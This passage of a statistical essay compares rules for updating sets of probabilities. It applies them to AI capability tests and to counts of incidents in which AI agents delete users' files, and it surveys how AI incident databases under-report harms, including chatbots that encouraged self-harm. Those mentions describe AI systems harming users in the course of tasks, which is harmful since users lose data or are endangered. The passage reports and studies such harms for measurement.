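Piatti and colleagues examine whether an analyst can avoid the problem by predicting the next test result, which everybody can see, instead of the next model's true state. If the analyst takes into account that the probability of a positive result must lie between f and d, the prediction stays at that whole range, which is 0.05 to 0.80 in the network test. If the analyst ignores this limit, applies the ordinary imprecise Dirichlet model to the results and then corrects for the errors, some of the resulting probabilities can be negative.

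The third version treats the test as perfect, as people who use the model usually do. This has given useful results in practice. Piatti and colleagues call the conflict between these results and their theorem a paradox and leave it unresolved.

Allowing for uncertainty about the error rates doesn't help either. The 2005 paper shows that, with an imprecise Dirichlet prior, the probabilities stay vacuous if the error rate differs between observations or if the analyst describes it with a continuous probability distribution.

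### Whether stronger priors solve the problem

In the 2009 theorem, the error rates are known exactly, so the result has a different cause from the tenfold range for the incident rate λ in the last section, which came from not knowing the reporting share r. Piatti and colleagues attribute this result to the extreme priors and suggest replacing near-ignorance with slightly stronger beliefs. Analysts could exclude every prior within some small distance of certainty, and preliminary experiments indicated that this restores learning.

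An example in the 2005 paper suggests that this concession is small. Out of 35 observations with a 20% error rate, 12 fall in one category. For nearly every prior in the set, the probability that the next case belongs to that category is at most about 0.34. It rises to 1 only for priors whose mean exceeds 0.99999.

To test the proposal on the network test, suppose the evaluators require t to stay at least a certain distance from 0 and from 1. With s = 2 and four positives among twenty models, the range for the next model is as follows:

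| Minimum distance of t from 0 and 1 | Lower posterior | Upper posterior |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.007 | 0.32 |
| One in a million | 0.000007 | 0.47 |
| One in a hundred million | 0.00000007 | 0.98 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

The upper posterior is fairly stable until the cut-off becomes extreme. The lower posterior depends almost entirely on the cut-off, because one false alarm is expected in twenty tests, and a person who is confident that no model has the capability can attribute four to bad luck. With forty positives among 200 models, the range is about 0.20 to 0.21 for all three cut-offs. The remedy therefore works if the record is long enough that the choice of cut-off no longer matters, but for a short record the cut-off largely determines the answer.

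Piatti and colleagues admit that the cut-off is arbitrary and would like to derive it from principles similar to symmetry and embedding. Using a cut-off also gives up the original goal of near-ignorance. Mangili and Benavoli report that no near-ignorance prior can satisfy the *strong learning principle* of the statistician Serafín Moral, which requires that learning be possible for any kind of likelihood. This seems a good reason to accept the loss, because an analyst who can't rule out trillion-to-one confidence in either direction will end up with a method that ignores evidence.

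However, strengthening the priors with a cut-off doesn't fix a bad likelihood. Suppose the evaluators test a single model repeatedly and allow priors up to 0.99. If there is a 10% chance that their prompting method never works on a capable model, as in an earlier example, the upper posterior never falls below 0.90, however many times the model fails.

### When nothing limits the reporting share

In the opposite case, an analyst has a definite prior but knows nothing about reporting. If r can be anywhere from 0 to 1, an empty record of file deletions, however long, leaves the upper estimate at its prior value of 4 a year, as the last section explained.

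A few reports raise the upper estimate. Three reports rule out r = 0, but r can still be arbitrarily close to 0, so the upper bound on the posterior mean is (2 + 3)/0.5 = 10. This bound is the same whether the three reports came in over one year or a hundred, because elapsed time provides almost no evidence about the risk if hardly anyone reports.

Even this assumes that r is the same for every λ. Suppose people report every deletion when there are fewer than 20 a year and none when there are more, perhaps because users come to regard deletions as normal. A century without a report would then raise the estimate from 4 to about 21 a year, because a low rate would have produced some reports by then. The higher the threshold, the higher the estimate would eventually be, with no upper limit.

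de Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, analyse this situation for observations that are missing for unknown reasons. In their example, 99% of people are healthy, and a perfect medical test would show whether a particular patient is. The result is missing. It is tempting to say that the patient is healthy with probability 0.99, as before. This is correct only if positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing, a condition that statisticians call *missing at random*. If positive results go missing 99 times as often as negative ones, the probability of health is one half. If only positive results go missing, the patient is certainly ill, and if only negative ones do, the patient is certainly healthy. An analyst who knows nothing about why results go missing therefore has to accept the whole range from 0 to 1, and the prior of 0.99 has no effect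 at all.

They prove that this happens whenever no state of the world forces the observation that was made and every state compatible with it is possible. In the three prisoners puzzle, which almost meets these conditions, the guard had to answer, and A's survival probability ended up between 0 and 1/2. If the guard could refuse to answer, the range after he named B would be 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon analyze the equivalent change to the Monty Hall game show, in which the host may decline to open a door.

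The damage is smaller if other evidence limits what the missing result could show. For such cases, they derive a *conservative updating rule*, which calculates the posterior for each value the missing result might have had and reports the lowest and highest. Suppose a developer ran the network test (d = 0.8, f = 0.05) and published nothing. With a prior of 20%, a negative result would have given 5% and a positive one 80%, so the rule gives a range of 5% to 80%. The rule assumes that the developer's silence is related to the capability only through the test result. If the developer also kept quiet because of something its engineers noticed in ordinary use, the true range is wider.

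Complete ignorance about the reasons for silence is arguably rare. In *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2014) derive a rule for cases where the process that hides observations is only partly unknown, so the analyst can avoid being too optimistic or too pessimistic. Partial knowledge can narrow a range considerably. If the evaluators are confident that the developer is at most three times as likely to withhold one kind of result as the other, the range for the capability shrinks from 5%–80% to 11%–37%. De Cooman and Zaffalon say that, under their own rule, further information about the missing data can refine the conclusions but never contradict them.

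People can therefore learn from a record of incidents or tests only under these conditions:

- The set of priors excludes beliefs arbitrarily close to certainty, or the record contains an observation that would be impossible if those beliefs were true.
- For an empty record to lower the upper estimate, the reporting share or detection rate has a known minimum, which must be above zero for reports and above the false-alarm rate for tests.
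- For reports or positive results to raise the lower estimate, the rate of false ones has a known maximum, low enough that errors alone would rarely produce the record.
- There is a known limit on how strongly the chance of a missing report or result depends on the risk that the analyst is trying to estimate.

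## Whether to keep, weight or discard candidate likelihoods

The analyst's prior mean was about four file deletions a year, and users reported three. Under that prior, the chance of exactly three reports is about 1 in 400 if r, the share of deletions that users report, is 0.05, and 1 in 8 if r is 0.5. The generalized Bayes rule does not account for this difference in probability. Its upper estimate of 9.1 deletions a year comes from r = 0.05, and its lower estimate of 5.0 comes from r = 0.5. Statisticians and economists disagree about whether this is a defect. Some would put a prior on r, some would drop the values that predicted the record badly, and some would change what the analyst extracts from the data before updating.

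### Keeping every candidate

The best argument for keeping every candidate is that the range of posteriors then contains the right one whenever the set of candidates contains the right prior and likelihood. The generalized Bayes rule, which keeps every candidate, also never leads to sure loss. An analyst who drops candidates after seeing the data can lose both guarantees.

Cattaneo (2014), in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, objects that the generalized Bayes rule discards information about which candidates predict well. He treats the credal committee as a group of agents who decide by unanimity but otherwise never interact. In his example, a coin is either fair or loaded, with a probability of 3/4 for one of its sides. One agent thinks it is equally likely to be fair or loaded towards heads, and the other thinks it is equally likely to be fair or loaded towards tails.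 The coin lands heads 77 times in 100 tosses. The first agent now gives heads on the next toss a probability of about 0.75, while the second still gives it 0.50. The record was over four million times as probable under the first agent's initial opinions as under the second's, but the rule still gives a range from 0.50 to 0.75.

A defender of the rule can reply that the group should not have included the second agent, who gave no probability to a coin loaded towards heads. If every agent had to give each of the three possibilities a prior probability of at least 1%, the 77 heads would bring them all to about 0.75. This is a good reply for coins, but it helps less with reporting shares, because an incident count depends only on the product of r and the incident rate λ. Agents who all take every value of r seriously can therefore still disagree about r, however many incidents are counted.

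Cattaneo proposes keeping all the agents but giving each a weight, equal to the probability it gave the data divided by the highest probability that any agent gave them. The second agent in the coin example would have a weight of less than one in four million, so an analyst could practically ignore it. These weights would also address the problem in the last section, where a person with trillion-to-one confidence blocked all learning, because that person's weight would soon be tiny. Cattaneo concedes that his rule can't be justified as a way to avoid sure loss. He sees a conflict between learning which agents are reliable and treating probabilities as betting prices.

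### A single prior on the reporting share

An ordinary Bayesian would give the unknown rate a probability distribution and average the likelihood over it, so the analyst wouldn't need a set of candidate likelihoods. *Standard Bayesian Approach to Quantized Measurements and Imprecise Likelihoods* (2015) argues that the standard definition of a likelihood handles imprecise likelihoods simply and correctly, and that the more elaborate methods are usable but unnecessary.

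Suppose the evaluators in the network test think that every detection rate d between 0.3 and 0.9 is equally likely. For one test, only the average, 0.6, matters. With a false-alarm rate f of 0.05, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.95 and lowers the probability of the capability from 20% to 9.5%. For ten negative results with the same unknown d, the whole distribution matters. A capable model would fail all ten tests with probability 0.003, about 29 times the probability if d were 0.6, mostly because d might be low. Averaging the likelihood of all ten results over d accounts for this. It also yields one probability, so there is no dilation, and free information can't lower the value of a bet.

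*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2019) applied this approach to tuberculosis in Brazil, using recorded cases from 2012 to 2014 for 557 regions, none of which had complete records. The model lets the true number of cases vary with conditions such as unemployment and crowding, and the reporting share vary with how quickly patients start treatment. The counts can't determine the average reporting share, so Stoner and colleagues took it from the World Health Organization's estimates that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in those three years.

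Stoner and colleagues first tested what happens when the prior for the average reporting rate is wrong. They simulated under-reported counts for 100 places, with a typical reporting rate of 50%, and refitted the model with priors of different centres and widths. The model's 95% intervals covered the true counts well unless the prior was both narrow and far from the truth. For the tuberculosis data, the World Health Organization's figures implied a prior with 95% of its probability between about 77% and 94%. The simulations suggested that with a prior this narrow, the intervals would become unreliable if the true average rate were below about 82% instead of the expected 88%. The team therefore widened the prior to about 70% to 96%.

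In one simulated case, the prior was centred on 65% when the true value was 50%, and the estimate moved towards the true value. Stoner and colleagues conclude that the prior does not entirely determine the model's results, at least in an idealised setting. This is probably because their model assumes a particular curve for how reporting varies between places, and the curve's shape gives a little information about its level. An analyst with one yearly count of file deletions has no such curve to learn from.

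With one incident rate and one reporting share, even unlimited data would reveal only the product rλ. Bradshaw and Blei show that the posterior for r then stops narrowing when it reaches the distribution that the priors imply for r once rλ is known, and that it need not be centred on the true value. For the file deletions, suppose three reports arrive every year forever, so the analyst learns that rλ = 3. The estimate of λ then depends on the priors as follows:

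| Prior for r between 0.05 and 0.5 | Gamma prior for λ with mean 4 | Vaguer gamma prior for λ with mean 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | 8.0 | 12 |
| Equal ratios equally likely (0.05–0.1 as likely as 0.25–0.5) | 8.5 | 16 |

All four analysts have the same infinite record, and none has made a mistake. The one with the estimate of 8.0 would also be 95% sure that λ is below 12, even though 60 deletions a year would explain the record equally well. Making the priors as vague as possible doesn't help. Bradshaw and Blei cite a result by Moreno and Girón that a uniform prior for r from 0 to 1, combined with either of two standard uninformative priors for λ, gives an infinite expected number of incidents.

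In their own study of sexual assault at American colleges, Bradshaw and Blei had better information than this, from a national survey that asks people about crimes, including ones they didn't report. Their prior for the share of assaults that victims report was centred on 22%, with half its probability between 10% and 43%. The model's estimates of the national share rose from 17% in 2014 to 24% in 2018, while its estimates of the assault rate stayed near 2.7 per 1,000 students. They infer that the growth in reports more likely came from better reporting than from more assaults.

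This inference probably depends partly on the priors. For any one college, the priors let the reporting share vary from year to year by about 40% but the assault rate by only about 10%, so a rise in reports fits a change in reporting more easily than a change in assaults. That assumption may well be right, but the college counts aren't enough to confirm it. When Bradshaw and Blei assumed that survey respondents also conceal some assaults, their estimates of the overall assault rate and reporting share changed more than their estimates of which colleges differ from one another.

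A prior on r is therefore only as good as the evidence behind it. Stoner and colleagues had studies of the same disease in the same country and years. An analyst who chooses a uniform prior for lack of anything better gets a precise-looking answer from an arbitrary choice. Any prior for r between 0.05 and 0.5 that doesn't depend on λ gives an estimate within the range from the generalized Bayes rule, so that range shows what all such analysts could conclude.

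### Discarding candidates that fit badly

A compromise is to keep a set but remove the members that explain the data worst. Maximum-likelihood updating, the strictest version, keeps only the best-fitting members. Epstein and Schneider use a less strict test. They call each combination of a prior and a sequence of likelihoods a theory, and they keep a theory if it gives the data at least α times the probability that the best theory gives them, for a threshold α between 0 and 1. They repeat the test whenever new data arrive, so a theory rejected earlier can return. If each theory is a single parameter value, this is the usual likelihood-ratio test, and a threshold of 0.15 corresponds to the 5% significance level.

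For the urns that change with every draw, Epstein and Schneider report that after three black balls in five draws, a threshold of 0.1 gives a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 that the coin ball is black. Discarding nothing gives a range of 0.37 to 0.82, which is only slightly wider, because a short record seldom makes any theory fit ten times worse than the best one.

With three reports of deleted files in one year, the probability of the record under a given r is r³/(0.5 + r)⁵. Within the allowed range, it is highest at r = 0.5. Discarding values of r for which the probability is less than a tenth of that maximum removes those below about 0.1, which lowers the upper estimate of λ from 9.1 to about 8.35.

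| Rule | Values of r that remain | Range of the estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.05 to 0.5 | 5.0 to 9.1 |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 5.0 to 8.35 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.5 | 5.0 to 6.75 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Cheng proposes *relative maximum-likelihood updating*, which shrinks the whole set towards its best-fitting members instead of cutting off the worst ones. A shrinkage of one half replaces each candidate with an equal mixture of itself and the best candidate. For the deletions, every member of the new set then gives r = 0.5 a prior probability of at least 50%, and the estimates range from 5.0 to 5.6. Even a shrinkage of one tenth lowers the upper estimate to about 6.8. The choice of rule can also overturn a result. Other economists had found that a sender can gain from deliberately ambiguous messages, assuming the receiver updates every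 prior. Cheng shows that this scheme does worse than ordinary persuasion if the receiver leans even slightly towards maximum likelihood.

The analyst can learn about reporting from the three reports of deleted files only through the prior on λ. A low r fits badly because the analyst expected about four deletions a year, and 5% of four is far fewer than three. An analyst who expected 40 a year (a gamma prior with shape 2 and rate 0.05) would instead take the same three reports as evidence of poor reporting, because r = 0.075 would fit best and r = 0.5 would make the record less than a fifth as probable.

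The effect grows as the record lengthens. If three reports arrive every year, the range approaches 6 to 60 deletions a year without discarding, and 6 to 14 with a threshold of 0.1 and the prior mean of 4. If users really report one deletion in twenty, the true rate is 60 and the analyst will confidently exclude it. An analyst with good grounds for the prior should welcome the narrower range, because the prior already made a rate of 60 nearly impossible. But analysts often choose a gamma prior for convenience, and the discarding rule then excludes low reporting rates because of that choice rather than evidence about users.

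Discarding has a different effect on capability tests. Earlier, one positive and four negative results with a single unknown d gave a probability between 0.0006 and 0.31 that the model has the capability. The low end came from d = 0.9, under which a capable model would be very unlikely to produce this record. The evaluators can't reject d = 0.9 on that basis, because they don't know that the model is capable, and its failures are easy to explain if it isn't. Averaged over both possibilities, the record is about 70% as probable under d = 0.9 as under d = 0.3, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep both values. If the evaluators already knew that the model was capable, the record would be about 800 times less probable under d = 0.9 than under d = 0.3, and they could safely drop d = 0.9.

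Maximum-likelihood updating would keep only d = 0.3 and put the probability of the capability at exactly 0.31. Here it selects the most alarming value, but in the deletions example it selected the most reassuring one, so it is not a reliable way to be cautious.

### Heyen's objection to the threshold

Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity – A Note on the Belief Dynamics of Epstein and Schneider (2007)*, shows that discarding can make a cautious person prefer the option they know less about. He describes two urns, each holding one black ball, one white ball and a third that may be either. In the first urn, a fair coin decided the third ball's colour. In the second, nobody knows how the colour was chosen, and the person allows every prior. As in Ellsberg's example, a cautious person prefers to bet on the first urn for either colour.

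Now a black ball is drawn from each urn and put back. For the first urn, the probability that the next ball is black rises from 1/2 to 5/9, or about 0.56. For the second, suppose the person uses a threshold of 0.8. The best-fitting prior is certainty that the third ball is black, which gave the draw a probability of 2/3. The person therefore drops every prior that gave the draw a probability below 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, including the even-odds prior at 0.50. The remaining priors put the probability of another black ball at 7/12 or more, or about 0.58. The cautious person now prefers to bet on black from the second urn, even though nobody knows how it was filled.

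In this urn, any threshold below 0.75 prevents the reversal after one draw. But Heyen proves that every positive threshold allows the reversal for some urn and some series of draws. Epstein and Schneider treat the threshold as a feature of the person, so adjusting it for each urn would defeat its purpose. Heyen offers two modifications of their rule that avoid the reversal.

A similar reversal can occur with incident records. Suppose an operator is choosing between two agents that each had three reported deletions in a year. Users report one in five of the first agent's deletions and a share between 0.05 and 0.5 of the second's. With the same prior for both, the estimate for the first agent is 7.1 deletions a year. The upper estimate for the second is 9.1 if the operator keeps every candidate likelihood, but 6.75 if the operator discards candidates using a threshold of 0.5. With the threshold,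 the operator would choose the second agent because its reporting is poorly understood. If the deletions are equally harmful, this is a bad reason, and it would reward a developer for not examining its reporting system.

### Rates that change from one result to the next

Discarding candidate likelihoods causes worse problems if the unknown rate can differ for every result. *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (Cheng, 2026) gives an example about film recommendations. A streaming service knows that either every user likes a film with probability 1/3, or each user likes it with probability 3/5 or 1, in an unknown mixture. Suppose the true probability is 1/3 for everybody, and about a third of the users who see the film like it. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the second possibility can always be made to fit the results better, by assigning probability 1 to everyone who liked the film and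 3/5 to everyone who didn't. The service concludes that the film is popular and promotes it heavily, which is worse for the service than a mild recommendation.

More data makes this worse, because the tailored explanation has one adjustable value for every user. After 90 users, 30 of whom liked the film, the data are less than a tenth as probable under the true explanation as under the tailored one, so a threshold of 0.1 would discard the true explanation. Cheng compares the problem to overfitting. He proves that a method can guarantee results at least as good as ignoring the data, whichever process is true, only if it keeps the true process.

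Under Cheng's alternative, the service keeps a process only if its average probability across the sampled users is close to the share who liked the film. Every process in the popular group has an average of at least 3/5, so a share of 1/3 rules them all out. The true process survives because, by the law of large numbers, the observed share settles near the true average as the sample grows. For finite samples, Cheng provides a test that keeps the true process with a probability chosen in advance. He also applies the method to an existing model of people learning from others who differ from them. Updating every prior in that model can leave permanent ambiguity, but with his method the ambiguity vanishes in the long run.

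The network test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.2, the detection rate can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9 on each attempt, and a model that lacks the capability produces 20 positives in 100 tests. An explanation that assumes d = 0.9 for each positive and 0.3 for each negative makes this sequence about 270 million times as probable as the truth does. Starting from a prior of 20%, the three approaches give very different answers:

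- *Keeping every candidate* gives a range from almost 0 to almost 1.
- *Discarding by likelihood* leaves only explanations under which the model almost certainly has the capability, which is wrong.
- *Updating on the total* gives an upper posterior of about 2%, because a capable model would produce at least 30 positives on average.

The total number of positives works better because an evaluator who uses it can't choose each test's detection rate to match that test's result. The worst case is then a rate of 0.3 for every test, and 20 positives in 100 are about 13 times less probable at that rate than at 0.2.

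Averaging measurements before updating has the same advantage. Suppose each measurement has a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation between 1 and 3 that may differ each time. If a person updates on each measurement separately and allows every combination of standard deviations, some combinations treat all the high measurements as precise and all the low ones as imprecise, and others do the reverse. If the true standard deviation is always 2, the range of estimates never gets narrower than about 1.7 on either side of the truth. If the person first takes the plain average of n measurements, its standard deviation is at most 3/√n for every combination, and the estimate converges on the truth.

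A total or an average discards information about individual results. Suppose the evaluators improved the prompt for the last ten attempts, and most of the positives came from those ten. The total leaves out that pattern, which is the most important fact in the record. They can avoid this by keeping a separate total for each prompt.

Cheng proves that if the data can't identify the true process uniquely, no method of revising the set, averaging included, guarantees an improvement for every possible decision. His guarantee holds for decisions in which all the options become better or worse together, as when more popularity always raises the payoff of every kind of recommendation.

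### Dempster's rule and the geometric rule

Two older rules for updating sets of probabilities take the extremes of the numerator and denominator of Bayes' fraction separately, instead of finding the extremes of the whole fraction. Gong and Meng define *Dempster's rule* by its upper posterior, which is the highest probability of the hypothesis and the evidence together divided by the highest probability of the evidence. The *geometric rule*, which Suppes and Zanotti proposed as an alternative, defines the lower posterior as the lowest probability of the hypothesis and the evidence together divided by the lowest probability of the evidence.

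Applied to one network test with d between 0.3 and 0.9, f = 0.05 and a prior of 20%, they give single numbers:

| Rule | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 0.60 to 0.82 | 0.026 to 0.156 |
| Dempster's | 0.82 | 0.156 |
| Geometric | 0.60 | 0.026 |

Dempster's rule in effect uses the value of d that makes the observed result most probable, so d is 0.9 after a positive result and 0.3 after a negative one. Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same numbers here. The geometric rule uses the value of d that makes the result least probable. Each rule would therefore need the test's detection rate to depend on whether the result was positive or negative.

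Gong and Meng make the same criticism using the three prisoners problem. Whichever name the guard gives, Dempster's rule puts A's probability of survival at 1/2 and the geometric rule puts it at 0. For Dempster's rule to be right in both cases, the guard would have to be certain to name B and also certain to name C if A will live, which is impossible. A could also raise his estimate from 1/3 to 1/2 before hearing the name, since either name would lead to 1/2.

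The capability test produces the same sure loss if the range of d includes f. With d between 0.02 and 0.9, Dempster's rule raises the prior of 0.20 to 0.82 after a positive result and to 0.205 after a negative one. The geometric rule lowers it to 0.09 and 0.026. The generalized Bayes rule dilates in this case, so an evaluator who switches to either of these rules to avoid a range that always widens would get a probability that moves in the same direction whatever the test result.

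Dempster's rule can narrow a probability range that starts at 0 to 1, meaning complete ignorance, but the generalized Bayes rule can't. Gong and Meng use an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman in which the world's greatest boxer fights its greatest wrestler, and nobody knows who is likely to win. A fair coin is also tossed. A witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Dempster's rule moves the boxer's chance from the range of 0 to 1 to exactly 1/2. It would do the same if the witness had reported that the coin and the fight did not match. The coin has nothing to do with the fight, so it is hard to see what anyone has learned about the boxer. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the boxer's range stays at 0 to 1, but the probability that the coin landed heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the range of 0 to 1, which many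 people find equally odd.

### Matching the rule to what is known

A prior on the reporting share or detection rate is the best choice if somebody has measured it for similar incidents or tests. The prior should be wider than the measurement suggests, as it was in Stoner and colleagues' work, because a narrow prior in the wrong place does more damage than a wide one. If the analyst knows only the limits of the rate, the generalized Bayes rule represents that knowledge more faithfully than a uniform prior. An analyst who must give a single figure can publish the range next to it to show how much the figure depends on the prior.

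Discarding candidate likelihoods is safest when one unknown rate applies to the whole record, the analyst listed the candidates before seeing the data, and the data are enough to distinguish the candidates without help from the prior. Repeated tests on a model with a confirmed capability meet these conditions, but a plain incident count doesn't. An analyst can check the last condition by repeating the calculation with a very different prior on the incident rate. If the rule then discards the other end of the range for r, the evidence against the values it first discarded came from the prior.

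If the rate may change from one result to the next, the analyst should group the results by recorded conditions, add them up within each group, and update on the totals. Dempster's rule and the geometric rule suit none of these cases, because a test's detection rate is the same whatever its result.

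## What is known about reporting and detection rates for AI

The ranges used so far, 0.05 to 0.5 for the reporting share r and 0.3 to 0.9 for the detection rate d, were assumptions. No published study appears to have measured r for AI incidents in general, or for agents that delete files. Researchers have described how an incident reaches a database, measured a few related shares, and pieced together estimates for some kinds of harm. The evidence on d mostly shows that the same model can get very different results under different conditions.

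### From event to record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six stages. If an AI agent deletes a user's files, the stages are as follows:

1. *Detection:* the user notices that the files are gone.
2. *Attribution:* the user realises that the agent deleted them and doesn't blame the disk.
3. *Recording:* somebody makes a record, such as a saved log, and the record survives.
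4. *Disclosure:* the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. *Capture:* the database picks up the report.
6. *Scope:* the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Mengesha and colleagues don't give probabilities for the stages, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose each stage lets through between 0.5 and 0.9 of the incidents that reach it. The reporting share r is the product of the six rates, so it lies between 0.5⁶ (about 0.016) and 0.9⁶ (about 0.53). These bounds differ by a factor of 34, although each stage is uncertain by a factor of only 1.8. Three reports a year could then correspond to a long-run rate of about 6 to 192 incidents a year. The range of 0.05 to 0.5 used earlier corresponds to six stages that each let through between 0.61 and 0.89.

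The extremes require all six stages to be at the same end of their ranges. If the six rates were unrelated and every value from 0.5 to 0.9 were equally likely for each, r would be between roughly 0.05 and 0.24 in 95% of cases, only a fivefold range. But Mengesha and colleagues argue that the biases at the different stages compound. A shocking answer from an American chatbot is easy to notice, to blame on AI and to turn into a news story. Harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may be unlikely to get through any of the stages. Unlike the link between d and f in the capability tests, which ruled out the extreme combinations, a link between the stages makes the extremes more plausible, so the wider range is safer for an analyst who doesn't know how visible a type of incident is.

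Evidence about a single stage can still set a maximum for r, because r can't be higher than the rate at any one stage. If a survey showed that users blame the agent for only one deletion in ten, r would be at most 0.1, and three genuine reports a year would imply at least 30 deletions. A minimum for r is much harder to establish, because it requires a minimum for each of the six stages. Partial evidence can therefore show that a risk is larger than the record suggests, but rarely that it is small.

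### How the databases collect cases

Most studies of AI incidents use three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteer submissions, which human editors review. According to Mengesha and colleagues, by mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about, although some use keyword alerts or search foreign-language news with translation tools. Which incidents the database captures therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people read. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that most of the top contributors come from civil society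 and that such databases lack support from industry and government.

The OECD monitor is largely automated. It takes clusters of articles about the same event from a news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated stories. By mid-2026, it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Articles about one event published more than four days apart can become separate entries, which is a serious problem because coverage often continues for months or years.

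The AIAAIC Repository also accepts submissions from the public. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three collections and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together, and 6,129 came from the OECD monitor. AIAAIC therefore probably adds about 1,400 incidents that the AI Incident Database lacks.

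A larger database doesn't necessarily contain more distinct cases of a given kind. Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their search of the OECD monitor returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. In the much smaller AI Incident Database, six of 12 matches were individual cases.

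For children, the balance is different. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents, after removing duplicates, in which AI harmed a minor or plausibly could have: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The split may depend partly on which copy of a duplicate the team kept, but an analyst who used only the AI Incident Database would have missed most of these cases. The reporting share r therefore has to be specific to a database as well as to a kind of incident.

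The databases also define incidents differently, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD counts only events that led to harm. If a safeguard stops an agent from deleting a folder, the event can be an incident in the AI Incident Database but would be at most a hazard under the OECD's definition. The incident rate λ that an analyst is estimating therefore depends on the database. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so it excludes events that never get past the early stages of the funnel.

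Even the count k depends on judgement. Mengesha and colleagues asked three people to decide which database entries described injuries or damage caused by self-driving cars, and four people to do the same for the chatbot question. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.56 for the cars and 0.68 for the chatbots. A language model agreed with the human raters at least as well as they agreed with one another, but there were too few raters for a firm conclusion.

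### Which incidents get in

Mengesha and colleagues sort incidents into three groups by how likely they are to enter a database. The grouping is the team's judgement, since nobody has measured the probabilities. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people in regulated or fashionable fields, such as a fatal crash that a regulator investigates, are the most likely to be recorded. Cases that surface through lawsuits or academic surveys have a moderate chance, and slow, diffuse harms to people in remote or marginalised communities have the lowest.

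Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) similarly argue in *Scheming in the wild* that journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional or deadly, so technical failures that kill nobody are unlikely to reach a database that relies on the press. Most file deletions would fall into this group. The share of deletions that gets reported could therefore be far below the share of fatal crashes that does, and an average over all AI incidents would be a poor estimate of either.

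The preference for new stories also makes it plausible that r falls as λ rises. If r does fall this way, an empty record can raise a risk estimate.

Allmendinger and colleagues report that large companies with English-speaking customers are also over-represented. Among the incidents they could match to companies' financial filings, five firms (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76%. These firms also run some of the most widely used AI systems, so the figure reflects both news coverage and use.

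### How large the gap is

A few researchers have measured shares that bear on one stage of the funnel, or on a neighbouring field:

| What was measured | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in generative-AI cloud services that automated monitors caught (Sidhu and colleagues) | 61.7% | Failures that became known |
| Consumer-fraud victims who complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (Mengesha and colleagues) | 4.8% | Victims identified in surveys from 2005 to 2017 |
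| AI incidents that the company involved reported in its financial filings (Allmendinger and colleagues) | 1.7% | 1,901 incidents already in public databases |
| Collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft that reached the US aviation regulator (Wei and Heim) | 91% | Estimated total of such collisions |

None of these figures is the share of incidents that get reported to an AI incident database. The first is the share of failures that monitors detected, and people reported the other 38.3%. It probably overstates the share that monitors catch, because the total leaves out failures that neither monitors nor people noticed. It also comes from companies that monitor their own servers, whereas most users of an AI agent have no monitoring.

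The fraud figure measures how often harmed people come forward, but it predates today's AI tools and concerns complaints to official bodies. The figure for financial filings starts from incidents that were already public, so it can't show how many stayed hidden, but it does show that companies' own filings supply very little of the public record. The aviation figure shows what a mature system can achieve. Aviation reports come from one central system and at least ten others, and air traffic staff contribute 7% of the reports. AI has no comparable network, so 91% is a plausible ceiling for r at present.

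For some harms, researchers have estimated the total from several partial sources. These estimates are much less certain than the measured shares, but a few are so far above the database counts that even large errors wouldn't explain the difference.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million conversations with Americans in 2025. They started from OpenAI's figure that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied this by the estimated number of Americans using chatbots each week and by the share of unsuitable answers, which they put at about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. They assumed that other companies' chatbots perform like ChatGPT, and they treat the estimate as uncertain by a factor of two. Even if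 it were a hundred times too high, there would be 40,000 such conversations, compared with six individual cases in the AI Incident Database. This comparison is of little use for estimating how many deaths go unreported, because deaths are much more likely to be reported than bad answers.

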